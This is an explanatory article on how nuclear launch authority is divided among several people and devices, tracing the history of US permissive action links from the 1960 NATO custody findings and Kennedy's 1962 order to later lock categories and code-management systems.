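# Two-person and multi-key launch authorisation in nuclear command systems, and what its history shows about collective control

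## What steps lie between an order and a nuclear launch?

A nuclear command system consists of the people, procedures, communications and devices through which a government can order the use of its nuclear weapons and keep anyone else from using them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American one includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Only some parts bear on who can launch: coded locks, sealed cards, keys and crew rules. They are meant to ensure that no single person below the top of government, and no single faulty device, can fire a weapon. "Two-person" and "multi-key" authorisation are loose names for rules of this kind, which make a launch depend on several people acting together.

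A nuclear launch takes four steps. A leader orders the launch (authorisation). Those who receive the order check that it is genuine (authentication). A code unlocks the weapon or its launcher so that it can respond to a launch command (enabling). A crew then performs the final physical acts, such as turning keys (execution). Each step has a different control, so the popular phrase "the launch code" is misleading, because it lumps together several codes that do different jobs and are held by different people.

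### One order, from the president to the crew

Suppose American satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and the missiles seem to be heading for the United States. Warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way, and officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference until it includes the president. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the next steps. If the president wants to discuss a nuclear strike, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre opens a formal "nuclear decision conference". A military aide who accompanies the president everywhere carries the "football", a briefcase containing communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options.

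Advisers can inform and argue with the president, but the president does not need their agreement to order a launch, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president who wants to retaliate before an attack lands also has little time for argument. A missile from Russia could arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. A president who waits until the attack has landed, or who orders nuclear use first, has longer.

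Authentication happens twice. The president must prove his identity to the command centre using a plastic card, nicknamed the biscuit, which carries a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates each day. The code shows that the speaker is the president but cannot unlock anything, so Knight-Boyle calls it a common misconception that the president holds "the nuclear codes".

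The command centre then turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted order of reportedly about 150 characters. It contains the chosen strike plan, the time to launch, authentication codes for the crews and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Knight-Boyle thinks the centre could send it within a minute of the president's order, while an account published by the Arms Control Association allows a couple of minutes. Each crew that receives the message opens a locked safe, takes out a sealed card and compares the codes on it with those in the message. A match confirms that the sender had the right codes but gives the crew no information about the reasons for the order.

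Enabling depends on the other set of codes in the same message. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, crews in all three branches of the strategic force (land-based missiles, submarines and heavy bombers) need a code from outside before they can use their weapons. Crews do not have that code in peacetime. It is sent only after the president has selected an attack option, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Some weapons also have a permissive action link (PAL), a lock in or on the weapon that prevents it from being armed until someone enters the right code.

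Authentication and enabling are separate steps, though they are easily confused because both involve codes and both arrive in one message. Authentication gives a crew grounds to believe an order, but a crew bent on launching could ignore a mismatch. Enabling acts on the equipment, so the crew cannot launch without the code, whatever it intends.

The last step is to carry out the order. In an underground control centre, a crew of two officers enters the number of the strike plan into the launch computers, unlocks the missiles and turns its keys together at the appointed time. This counts as one "launch vote", and normally two crews must vote before the missiles launch. On a submarine, Knight-Boyle reports, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get a fire-control key, four officers take part in the launch, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives.

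A thief with the president's card could at most try to impersonate him to the command centre. Someone who stole an unlock code would still need to reach a weapon or persuade crews to act. A crew holding its keys has no use for them until the launch message arrives.

### What the designers feared

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) sets four standards that every American nuclear weapon system must meet. A weapon in an accident must not produce a nuclear yield. Nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release a weapon without a war order or other direction from a competent authority. Nobody may arm, launch or release one inadvertently. The weapon must also be secure against theft and loss of control. The standard on deliberate acts covers several kinds of culprit, which are worth separating because a control that stops one may not stop another.

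| Feared misuse | What it would look like | Controls that answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue officer | A commander orders a strike that nobody above him authorised | Unlock codes that he does not hold; authentication by the crews |
| Rogue crew | The people at the console agree among themselves to launch | Unlock codes from outside; a required vote by another crew |
| Ally holding the weapon | Troops of a host country seize or use an American weapon on their soil | PALs; custody by American troops; dual key |
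| Thief | Outsiders, or insiders helping them, carry a weapon off | Guards, barriers and staff screening; PALs and self-disabling devices if those fail |
| Forged order | A false message reaches a crew that is willing to obey a true one | Sealed authentication codes |
| Accident | A crash, fire or lightning strike sets off the weapon | Switches and barriers that isolate the firing system |

Engineers and officials divide these controls into three categories. Safety controls guard against accidents, and security controls guard against theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. Use control covers the devices and procedures that prevent unauthorised use while permitting authorised use. The categories overlap in practice, and the Department of Defense requires decisions about any one of them to consider the effect on the others.

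Of the three, only safety has numerical limits in the handbook. Under normal conditions, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In a credible accident, the limit is one in a million. Engineers try to meet these limits with parts that fail predictably. A "stronglink" is a switch that keeps electrical energy away from the firing system until it receives a particular pattern of pulses. A "weaklink" is a component needed for detonation that fails early in a fire or crash, disabling the weapon before the stronglink fails.

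A human operator must enter the pattern for one of the stronglinks. Although it resembles a launch code, the pattern need not be secret, because designers chose it so that lightning or a short circuit would almost never imitate it. A PAL code has to defeat an intelligent adversary who can steal, guess or tamper. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, distinguishes safety features, which guard against accidents, from control features, which guard against deliberate misuse, but adds that some devices do both. Engineers can test the physics of an accident but have no equivalent test for a disloyal officer, which is probably why nobody offers a comparable one-in-a-million figure for the risk he poses.

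The table omits the danger of a valid order that should never have been given, because of how officials define the problem. The department's manual defines an "unauthorized launch" as a deliberate launch or release before the execution of an emergency war order, so a strike that follows a genuine order from the president falls outside the definition, however rash the order. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that past reforms aimed to prevent launches by rogue commanders and mistakes by crews, whereas reformers today worry about an unwise first strike. The codes and keys introduced by those past reforms give no protection against a president who orders such a strike, since the order itself starts the process in which crews use them.

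### Always and never

Launch controls must prevent misuse without blocking an authorised launch. A state that relies on nuclear deterrence wants its enemies to believe that its weapons will work even after a surprise attack has destroyed the capital and half the radios. If preventing misuse were the only aim, the controls would be simpler, and a government could store its warheads in pieces. The handbook says that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never in any other circumstances.

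Peter Feaver, the political scientist who wrote *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), calls this the always/never dilemma. Scott Sagan uses the phrase in a passage reproduced as *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, where he writes that political authorities have asked the military commands "to do the impossible". The two aims conflict because a measure that makes a weapon harder to misuse usually adds one more thing that can be missing when a real order comes.

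Elliott describes the clearest example of the trade-off between keeping weapons usable and preventing their unauthorised use, which is the choice of where to keep the unlock codes. If one headquarters holds all the codes, an enemy could make the entire stockpile useless by destroying that headquarters or just cutting its communications. If lower-level commanders also hold copies, the force can survive the loss of the headquarters, but more people can leak the codes or use them without permission. Better locks do not remove this trade-off, because the location of the code matters more when the lock cannot be picked.

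Under predelegation, a president authorises subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, for example when an attack has cut off or killed the political leadership. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, give the case for it, which is that an enemy gains less from striking the capital and the commander who retaliates acts on lawful instructions. But such a commander must already possess everything a legitimate launch order requires, because a coded lock he could not open would defeat the purpose. He could therefore make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him, and only his integrity would prevent it. Giles David Arceneaux of the University of Colorado also argues that governments which delegate the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis endanger strategic stability between states.

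Feaver and Geers add a third demand, which is stricter civilian control than anyone asks for with conventional weapons. This goes beyond "never", because a general might follow his instructions exactly when using a weapon and still take a decision that elected leaders wanted to keep for themselves.

In practice, both halves of the dilemma are matters of degree. The department's manual defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without assurance that it will not occur. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear force, estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything needed to commit a weapon. According to the Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the command does not combine that estimate with its weapon reliability figures, so the probability that an order would succeed from end to end is unknown.

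### Rules for dividing control

Most ways of spreading control over several hands are variations on a few rules.

The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people at any critical task, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, notes that it covers many stages of nuclear operations and maintenance, so it applies to work on a warhead as well as at a launch console. The Department of Defense also requires that both people have passed screening for reliability and know the task, since a guard who cannot tell a wrong wire from a right one cannot check a technician's work.

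Split knowledge divides a code so that no one person knows all of it. For instance, two officers might each know two digits of a four-digit combination. The protection is weaker than it sounds if the lock allows unlimited attempts, because an officer who knows two of the digits has only 100 possibilities to try, compared with 10,000 for someone who knows none.

In a dual-key arrangement, two governments must each act before anyone can use a weapon. The "keys" are not always physical. For American weapons assigned to NATO allies, an American unit keeps custody of the weapon and hands it to the allied unit only after receiving a valid order through two channels.

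The general form is a k-of-n rule, under which any *k* of *n* key-holders can act and fewer than *k* cannot. A key-holder is any person, crew, institution or machine whose consent the action requires. Two officers who must turn their keys together follow a 2-of-2 rule. An American missile squadron has five crews for its 50 missiles, and two crews must normally vote for a launch, so the squadron follows a 2-of-5 rule.

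Raising *k* serves the "never" side of the always/never dilemma, because more people must take part before a misuse succeeds. Raising *n* while *k* stays the same serves the "always" side, because more people can die or lose contact before a proper order fails. Under the 2-of-5 rule, an enemy has to silence four of the five crews to stop the squadron's own crews from launching. But five crews also make ten possible pairs, and any of those pairs could supply the votes for a launch nobody ordered if it also had the unlock code.

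## Why did the United States put coded locks on nuclear weapons?

In the 1940s and 1950s, American nuclear weapons had almost no coded locks. The government relied instead on controlling who held the weapons and who could get near them. This was manageable while civilians held a small number of bombs at a few sites in the United States. By 1960, however, American bombs were mounted on aircraft with foreign pilots, and on some airfields the only safeguard was one young man with a gun. The United States first introduced coded locks to make up for this weak control.

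### From civilian custody to allied runways

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians, and the armed services soon began trying to get them back. The Defense Department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) reports that officers argued that they needed instant access in an emergency, and that the men who would use a weapon in battle needed to handle and repair it beforehand. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the services to maintain. There was also a constitutional argument for keeping such a destructive force under civilians who answered directly to the president. The services gained ground as the arsenal grew, and by 1959 the Department of Defense had full custody of the weapons at military storage sites.

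That quarrel was about which Americans should hold the weapons, but dispersal to Europe brought in other governments. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), the United States relied on nuclear weapons there because it feared a Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe and could not, for political reasons, keep enough troops in the region to stop one. West Germany and Italy accepted the weapons without asking when or how they might be used, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*.

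American law required the United States to keep possession of the nuclear weapons, so under NATO's stockpile plan, allied troops had the aircraft, guns and missiles while American custodians kept the warheads. The rule was that nobody should be able to obtain a weapon without authorisation except by "an act of force".

Custodians could meet that standard with weapons that could be readied slowly. The warhead of an Honest John, a short-range rocket, normally stayed in storage. If the American commander had it mounted during a crisis, the custodian kept back the nuclear capsule or an arming plug until an authenticated order arrived, and the weapon could not detonate without that part. Aircraft on 15-minute alert left no time for these steps, so they stood ready with their bombs attached.

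Politicians disagreed about whether the law still held in such cases. Representative Chet Holifield, a senior member of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought the United States lost possession once the aircraft's wheels left the ground. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, thought attaching the bomb already amounted to joint custody. The Departments of State and Defense rejected both views.

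### Two keys for Thor and Jupiter

The Thor missiles in Britain and the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey were even harder to keep under American control. Their warheads were kept on the missiles, and the Department of Defense held that removing a vital part would delay a launch too much and might make the system less safe. American control therefore depended on an agreement between governments and a dual-key system. The department conceded to Anderson that two keys meant joint control of the missile, but insisted that the United States had full possession of the warhead because an American could block the launch.

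*Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), written by a State Department observer who toured ten NATO sites in April 1962, gives the best description of how this worked in practice. At each Jupiter launch position, an American officer sat in the launching van wearing three keys, one for each missile, which unlocked fuelling and the final preparations. A host-country officer kept a firing key in a safe and was to remove it only on an authenticated order from NATO's military headquarters.

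The host country's troops controlled the gate, guarded the missiles and ran the machinery, and the Americans could not lower a missile to reach the warhead without their help. One American air policeman walked the site, carrying a pistol for his own protection. The observer called American custody of the warheads "essentially symbolic". He thought that a determined crew could get the American officer out of the way, reach the electrical circuits and launch, and that replacing the officer's key with a combination lock would only delay them.

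He judged that the sites' security would stop anyone except a host government acting on a deliberate plan, or local forces in a revolt. Crews probably could not have aimed the missiles at new targets, because an American staff at headquarters did the calculations. But a host government acting on its own was the very danger the American key was supposed to guard against. His evidence concerns the Jupiters, so it does not show that custody of the Thors in Britain was equally weak.

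### What the inspectors found in 1960

A subcommittee led by Holifield had already seen the problem. In November and December 1960 it visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, went along as a consultant. He had helped Enrico Fermi build the first nuclear reactor and filmed the Hiroshima mission from an accompanying plane, and he later directed the laboratory (Garwin, 2015, *Harold M. Agnew*).

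The best-known story from the trip takes place on a runway in Germany or Turkey. An allied aircraft stood loaded with working nuclear weapons, with its foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

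The details of that story are unclear, but the 1962 survey described much the same scene at a German air base. Each alert aircraft had one American custodian with a pistol, standing almost beside a German guard with a machine pistol. The custodian could fire only to save his own life or when the German air force asked him to. A circle painted on the ground marked a zone that nobody was to enter alone. Originally, two Americans were supposed to check each other inside the circle. By 1962 the German guard counted as the second person, so the two-person rule no longer protected against misuse by German forces. The observer concluded that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to the weapons.

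He also noticed that the Americans applied the strictest security where the risk was lowest. At one Jupiter base, they alone controlled the storage area, although it rarely held warheads and had no means of launching them. They left security to the host country at the launch positions, where armed missiles stood ready. The American briefing officers there acknowledged the contrast.

In February 1961 Holifield sent the findings to President Kennedy, who had just taken office. In his letter for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), he warned of unauthorised use and accidental detonation under a "fictional" custody system. He explained his fears more fully in September 1962, when General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, appeared before the committee in closed session (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). Holifield worried about unstable allied governments, Communist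 infiltration and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". He was thinking of France, where gunmen had just shot at Charles de Gaulle's car and hit it, and he did not know who might take power if the next attempt succeeded.

### Agnew's lock and Kennedy's order

Agnew proposed an electronic lock on the weapon, with the master control in American hands. In a January 1961 memo, he described a small coded receiver in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon, connected by cable to a socket on the outside. The receiver would interrupt the weapon's arming circuits until someone sent the right signal through the socket. An ally that pushed the sentry aside would then gain very little, because the lock would be inside the bomb.

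Sandia, which engineered the non-nuclear parts of weapons, quickly produced a prototype lock and showed it to Congress in the spring of 1961. Kennedy, meanwhile, stopped further dispersal of nuclear weapons to the allies. By 1 May 1962 he had decided to resume it, officials told senior members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (*White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy*, 1962).

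Five weeks later, on 6 June 1962, Kennedy ordered the locks in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160). The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and the advice behind it from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four aims that a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before: stopping a lone psychotic, meeting the legal and political requirement of American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle, and making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. The available equipment could not fully achieve the last aim, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

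He then set out five programmes:

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Total cost | Estimated completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiters, and bombs for allied alert aircraft | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| 2 | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| 3 | The same, including those British systems | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
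| 4 | The same, plus weapons of US forces committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| 5 | The same, plus US weapons in Britain and on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the fifth option. Bombs and longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number to open. Wiesner proposed a mechanical combination lock over the arming plug's socket as a stopgap for some bombs and short-range weapons that engineers could not easily refit.

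The choice went further than Holifield's committee had wanted. The committee had asked for protection against allies and saboteurs, but it saw no need for locks on weapons "completely in our own hands". Holifield attributed part of the difference to the administration's wish to treat everyone in NATO alike. He had recently seen Washington apply that principle when it withheld one type of weapon from allied alert aircraft and then removed it from American ones as well.

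### Why commanders resisted and then agreed

Lemnitzer accepted that the locks were useful in some places, but he feared they would undermine the "always" half of the always/never dilemma by preventing troops from firing when ordered. Communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war, and American troops might be unable to fire their weapons because an explosion had destroyed the headquarters that kept the codes. A device rushed into service could, he said, "in effect" disarm its owners. Holifield had reason to share the worry about communications, since his subcommittee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

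The Joint Chiefs also argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough for their job. According to Bellovin, officers resented the suggestion that the American military could not be trusted.

Wiesner answered the fear of being locked out by arguing that headquarters could transmit the number wherever it could transmit an order to fire, and that some such link had to exist if anyone was to control the weapons. If a crisis demanded it, the president could also release the number to the American custodian in the field. The weapons would then be as ready as they had been before the locks, but an ally could again force the custodian to open one.

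In Bellovin's account, the generals eventually came to support the locks because they wanted to spread tactical weapons out and move them forward, and locks made this less risky. Tactical weapons are most useful near the front, where an advancing enemy is also most likely to capture them. With locks, commanders had less fear that Soviet troops would use captured weapons against NATO. Dispersal also made the weapons harder to destroy in a surprise attack. The Joint Chiefs had treated safety and readiness as competing aims, but here a control against misuse made it easier to keep the force ready.

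### The Jupiters in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis came four months after Kennedy's order. Some locks were already in place in Europe, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had none. Even Wiesner's quickest option would not have put locks on them until June 1963.

Kennedy therefore had to rely on the people at the launch sites. On his instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. The April survey had identified quick ways to do this. Small-arms fire would puncture a missile's thin skin and release the fuel, and a grenade could wreck the equipment in the launching van. Either would prevent a launch but leave the warhead within reach of whoever held the site. The plan also depended on a few Americans, outnumbered by the host country's guards, acting in time.

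### Two decades of installation

Kennedy's order did not lead to quick adoption, even though the National Security Council gave the locks the highest national priority in March 1963 (The President and the Bomb, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*). The government moved more cautiously outside Europe. In August 1963 the Department of Defense postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman, the new long-range missile based in the United States, until it had a feasibility report (The President and the Bomb, *Permissive Link for Minuteman*).

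Wiesner estimated that the whole European programme would be finished by August 1964. Ten years later, fighting broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey. The secretary of defense learned that many American tactical weapons still had no permissive action links, and that some of the local commanders wanted those weapons. Bellovin mentions an apparent standoff over them in 1974 between the army and the air force of one of the two countries, similar to the colonels' revolt that Holifield had imagined.

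Installation took about two more years, and many of the locks were simple. In 1981 about half of the American weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks, the type Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap 19 years earlier.

### Allies first, American officers later

The United States first sought locks because it distrusted its allies, and distrust of American officers shaped them only later. Holifield's committee wanted locks because of allied pilots and unstable governments. A task force under General Partridge reviewed the weapons in Europe during the Berlin crisis. It found the safeguards on American-controlled weapons adequate but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allies, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of National Security Archive text.

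The sequence was not strict. Wiesner's aims in 1962 included stopping misuse by American forces, and Kennedy's order covered American units in Europe. Some officers also privately doubted their own side. Bellovin quotes a general who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, and who had worried that Power "was not stable" and could launch the force himself.

For years, though, controls depended more on a crew's legal status than on judgements of its character. As late as January 1969, the National Guard, whose members were not employees of the Department of Defense, ran more than half of the active air defence units in the continental United States. At its nuclear-armed missile sites, a separate American detachment kept control of the arming plugs, much as custodians did for allies in Europe. The regular bomber and missile crews worked without coded locks, although their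 weapons were far larger.

That changed in the early 1970s, when officials began to take the threat from insiders seriously. Bombers and land-based strategic missiles had use-control systems by about 1977, although Bellovin reports that the missiles' launch code was set to eight zeros. Submarine-based missiles, which were never based on an ally's territory, had them by 1997.

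## How does a permissive action link work?

Entering the right code into a permissive action link (PAL) unblocks one step in the weapon's arming sequence so that the later steps can work, but it does not itself arm the weapon. An operator enters the digits on a controller connected to the weapon or, in some aircraft, mounted in the cockpit. The Department of Defense's definition of a PAL includes equipment and cables outside the weapon as well as the lock inside it.

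Officials intended the lock to work alongside guards and procedures. The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes PALs as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" on nuclear weapons.

### From combination locks to Category F

The first PALs were mechanical combination locks that blocked access to a part or connection the weapon needed. Early ones had three digits, and later versions had four to make the combination easier to split between people. Elliott points out, however, that these locks allowed unlimited attempts.

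The electrical locks that followed had letter categories. Category A, from the early 1960s, took a four-digit code from a handheld device and allowed unlimited attempts. Elliott thinks its designers assumed the weapon would stay in fairly secure custody. A rogue officer surrounded by colleagues could not try every combination, but a thief who had taken the weapon away could.

Category B locks allowed a crew to unlock a bomb from the cockpit, so the bomb could stay locked until shortly before release. Later Category B locks and all Category C locks also limited how many wrong codes could be entered. Categories D and F accept several codes, so a commander can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. They also accept training codes, which let crews practise the procedure without unlocking anything.

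The table combines a list from the website Nuclear Weapon Archive with other published descriptions, which skip from D to F.

| Type | Code length | Limited tries | Re-keying | Group codes | Disabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | 3 to 5 digits | No | Not reported | No | No |
| Category A | 4 digits | No | Not reported | No | No |
| Category B | 4 digits | Later version only | Yes | No | Lockout until reset (later version) |
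| Category C | 6 digits | Yes | Not reported | No | Lockout |
| Category D | 6 digits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can disable the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can disable the weapon |

Accounts differ on what happens after too many wrong codes. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a lockout, which in Category B lasts until someone resets the lock. Bellovin writes that the weapon permanently disables itself. Both may be right, for different models. The owner can reverse a lockout, but a permanently disabled weapon is unusable until a factory rebuilds it. Typing errors could then prevent a weapon from working when its use is authorised, which is the failure that the "always" half of the always/never dilemma concerns.

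### The odds of guessing a code

A code of *d* decimal digits has 10^*d* possible values. If the code is random and a guesser makes *t* different attempts, the chance of success is *t* divided by 10^*d*. The limits on attempts are not public, so the table below assumes ten as an illustration. The last column gives the chance of success for someone who already knows half the digits under a split-knowledge rule.

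| Code length | Possible codes | Chance in ten tries | Chance in ten tries, knowing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 12 digits | 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The limit on tries matters more than the length of the code. A thief with unlimited tries will open a four-digit lock in at most 10,000 attempts, but if the lock allows only ten, he has a 99.9 per cent chance of failing.

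Even with a limit on attempts, an officer who knows half of a four-digit code has a one-in-ten chance of finding the rest. Longer codes reduce this risk. Mathematical methods of splitting a secret can remove it, because a single share reveals nothing about the code.

Group codes slightly improve a guesser's odds because each lock accepts more than one code. A Category D lock accepted any of six, so ten guesses would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of unlocking it, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a lock with a single code. The added risk is small compared with the benefit of being able to unlock some weapons without unlocking all of them.

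### Why designers worried more about bypass

Someone without the code might try to bypass the lock, and a longer code would not prevent that. Bellovin writes that bypassing the early PALs was difficult but possible. Some had false markings to mislead anyone without the manual.

Hiding the lock was a weak defence against insiders, because many of them had the manual. Stevens, an engineer, describes the problem in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). He took over Sandia's work on the safety of weapon systems in August 1961 and noticed how much detail about electrical circuits appeared in military manuals and training courses. Sandia had supplied this material to help the services with repairs and bomb disposal. Stevens called this an "Achilles heel" in the protection against deliberate misuse. He checked how much design information the manuals for two thermonuclear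 weapons contained and how many copies the services would receive.

The Livermore laboratory in California, a rival designer of nuclear weapons, favoured a more radical approach. In 1961, while the American weapons laboratories were drafting a joint statement on nuclear safety, Livermore's Marvin Gustavson wrote a section promoting what Stevens calls an "extreme version of PAL". Stevens tried to have it removed. Gustavson replied that he had toned it down as much as he was going to, and that Livermore would otherwise withdraw its endorsement. The final statement recommended research into making weapons more tamper-resistant.

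When President Kennedy ordered locks in Europe in June 1962, he also directed the laboratories to keep working on better ones. The Atomic Energy Commission later gave Sandia the main responsibility, and Sandia adopted Livermore's concept.

A thief who has carried a weapon away may have weeks, good tools and expert help, and no lock will hold out forever under those conditions. The idea was therefore to make the weapon disable itself when someone tampered with it, so that an intruder who got past the lock would not have a working weapon. By 1964 Livermore had shown that this was feasible.

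The Department of Defense's handbook describes two systems of this type. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. A command disablement system must be started by a person and makes the warhead inoperable without violence. The automatic system is suited to a theft that no friendly soldier witnesses, while the manual one lets troops disable a weapon before an enemy overruns them. Not every American weapon has either system. Both also create a risk of losing a good weapon, the automatic system through a false alarm and the manual one through a hasty decision.

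It is hard to say how well these protections would work against a capable thief. Bellovin concludes that nobody appears able to bypass a Category F lock, but no outsider can test this. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says only that PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts. Delay is still valuable, because American security forces have standing instructions to recapture a lost weapon immediately.

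### Strong links and weak links are safety devices

Strong links and weak links, which people often confuse with PALs, protect against accidents rather than misuse. A modern American weapon encloses the parts essential to detonation in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity, and strong links are the gates in that barrier.

Each weapon has two strong links. One responds to a pattern that a person must enter, and the weapon does not store that pattern, so no internal fault can send it. The other responds when sensors detect the motion of a real delivery, such as a missile's flight through the atmosphere and back. Using two different strong links makes it very unlikely that both will fail. If each failed in one severe accident in a thousand, and the failures were independent, both would fail in one accident in a million.

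The weak links protect against a fire hot enough to destroy the gates and the barrier, because they fail before either of those does. Ideally they sit beside the strong links so that both are exposed to the same fire.

A strong link is easy to confuse with a PAL because it also requires a particular input and locks up if it receives the wrong one. According to Elliott, the input is usually a sequence of 24 events. Bellovin notes that the correct sequence is unclassified, so it offers no protection against a thief. This is true even if each event can take two forms, which would allow 2^24 sequences, or about 16.8 million, more than the number of six-digit PAL codes.

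Sandia insisted on keeping PALs separate from safety switches, using different hardware and assigning the work to different organisations. Stevens explains that the two devices need to operate at different times. A PAL should unlock as soon as possible after a valid order, so that the weapon is ready, whereas a safety switch should stay off for as long as possible, ideally until the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target. Using one switch for both jobs would reduce either readiness or safety.

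This conflict arose with the B61-5 bomb, the first weapon with the improved safety hardware. The Air Force kept it on alert in Europe aboard ageing F-4 fighters, which could not send the strong link's pattern in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to supply the pattern on the ground when they entered the PAL code, which he understood would happen late in the sequence. The Air Force instead bypassed the strong link at loading, so the bombs stood on peacetime alert with one of their two safety features disabled, even though the PAL was still locked. Stevens took the matter to more senior managers, though in his words "perhaps not high enough".

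### What the public record leaves out

Official documents describe the purpose and main categories of PALs and confirm that systems for disabling a weapon exist. They do not explain how a modern lock works inside, how a weapon detects tampering, or exactly what it then destroys. Elliott found plenty of speculation about the last point but no published details.

Bellovin tried to fill some of the gaps using published safety literature and documents obtained under freedom-of-information law. He thinks a PAL probably works like a strong link, by interrupting an electrical path the weapon needs, with a tamper-resistant skin to prevent bypass. Harold Agnew's 1961 memo proposing the lock supports the idea of an interrupted electrical path, at least for the earliest design. Bellovin also considered designs in which the code would decrypt information the weapon needs to detonate, but he found no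 published evidence for the best-known version. He wrote that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work.

Bellovin began the project because of a claim about the origin of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages or verify signatures without first sharing a secret key. Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency, had claimed that Kennedy's order led the agency to invent it in the 1960s. Bellovin found no sign that PALs needed or used the technique, though he suspects that the need to authenticate unlock codes may have led the agency to digital signatures.

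### Who holds the codes

With a good lock, preventing unauthorised use depends on controlling who has the code. Sharing the code widely makes misuse easier, but if only a few people hold it, it may be lost in an attack. Giving each group of weapons its own code helps a little, because a leaked code then exposes only that group.

Another method is to distribute the codes widely in encrypted form. Bellovin reports that air bases hold encrypted PAL codes. If headquarters is lost, a base then doesn't need to receive a new code over damaged communications, but it does need the key to decrypt the copy it has. He hypothesises that the message authorising a strike could carry this key. Somebody would still have to decide how many people may hold it.

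Codes must also change from time to time, in case someone has learned one. Changing them is risky if the people who carry the new codes to the weapons can read them. For decades the United States did this with equipment of different ages, built for different weapons. In 1995 Sandia began developing a replacement, described in Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete*. The new system's field equipment fits into a kit the size of a small suitcase and includes a cryptographic processor resembling a sturdy metal laptop. The software has about 160,000 lines of code.

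With this system and a modified B61 bomb, the new code stays encrypted all the way to the weapon. Sandia's engineers also mention "no-knowledge" systems, in which the person re-coding a weapon presumably never learns any part of the code.

The system first went into operation in Europe on 30 November, almost certainly in 2001. Sandia National Laboratories (2002) called the delivery a "significant security enhancement" for code operations there. Encryption reduces the number of people who can steal a code without reducing the number of places that can unlock a weapon. But re-keying and unlocking now depend more on software and special equipment working during a war.

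### What protection remains after release

Once a unit has the code for its weapons, the PAL no longer stops that unit from using them, but it still protects weapons that the code does not open. Guards and two-person rules also remain. The weapon's trajectory sensors still work too, so a thief who took an unlocked missile warhead would have to reproduce something like a missile's flight to detonate it. The American custody rules for weapons assigned to NATO allies also stay in force in wartime.

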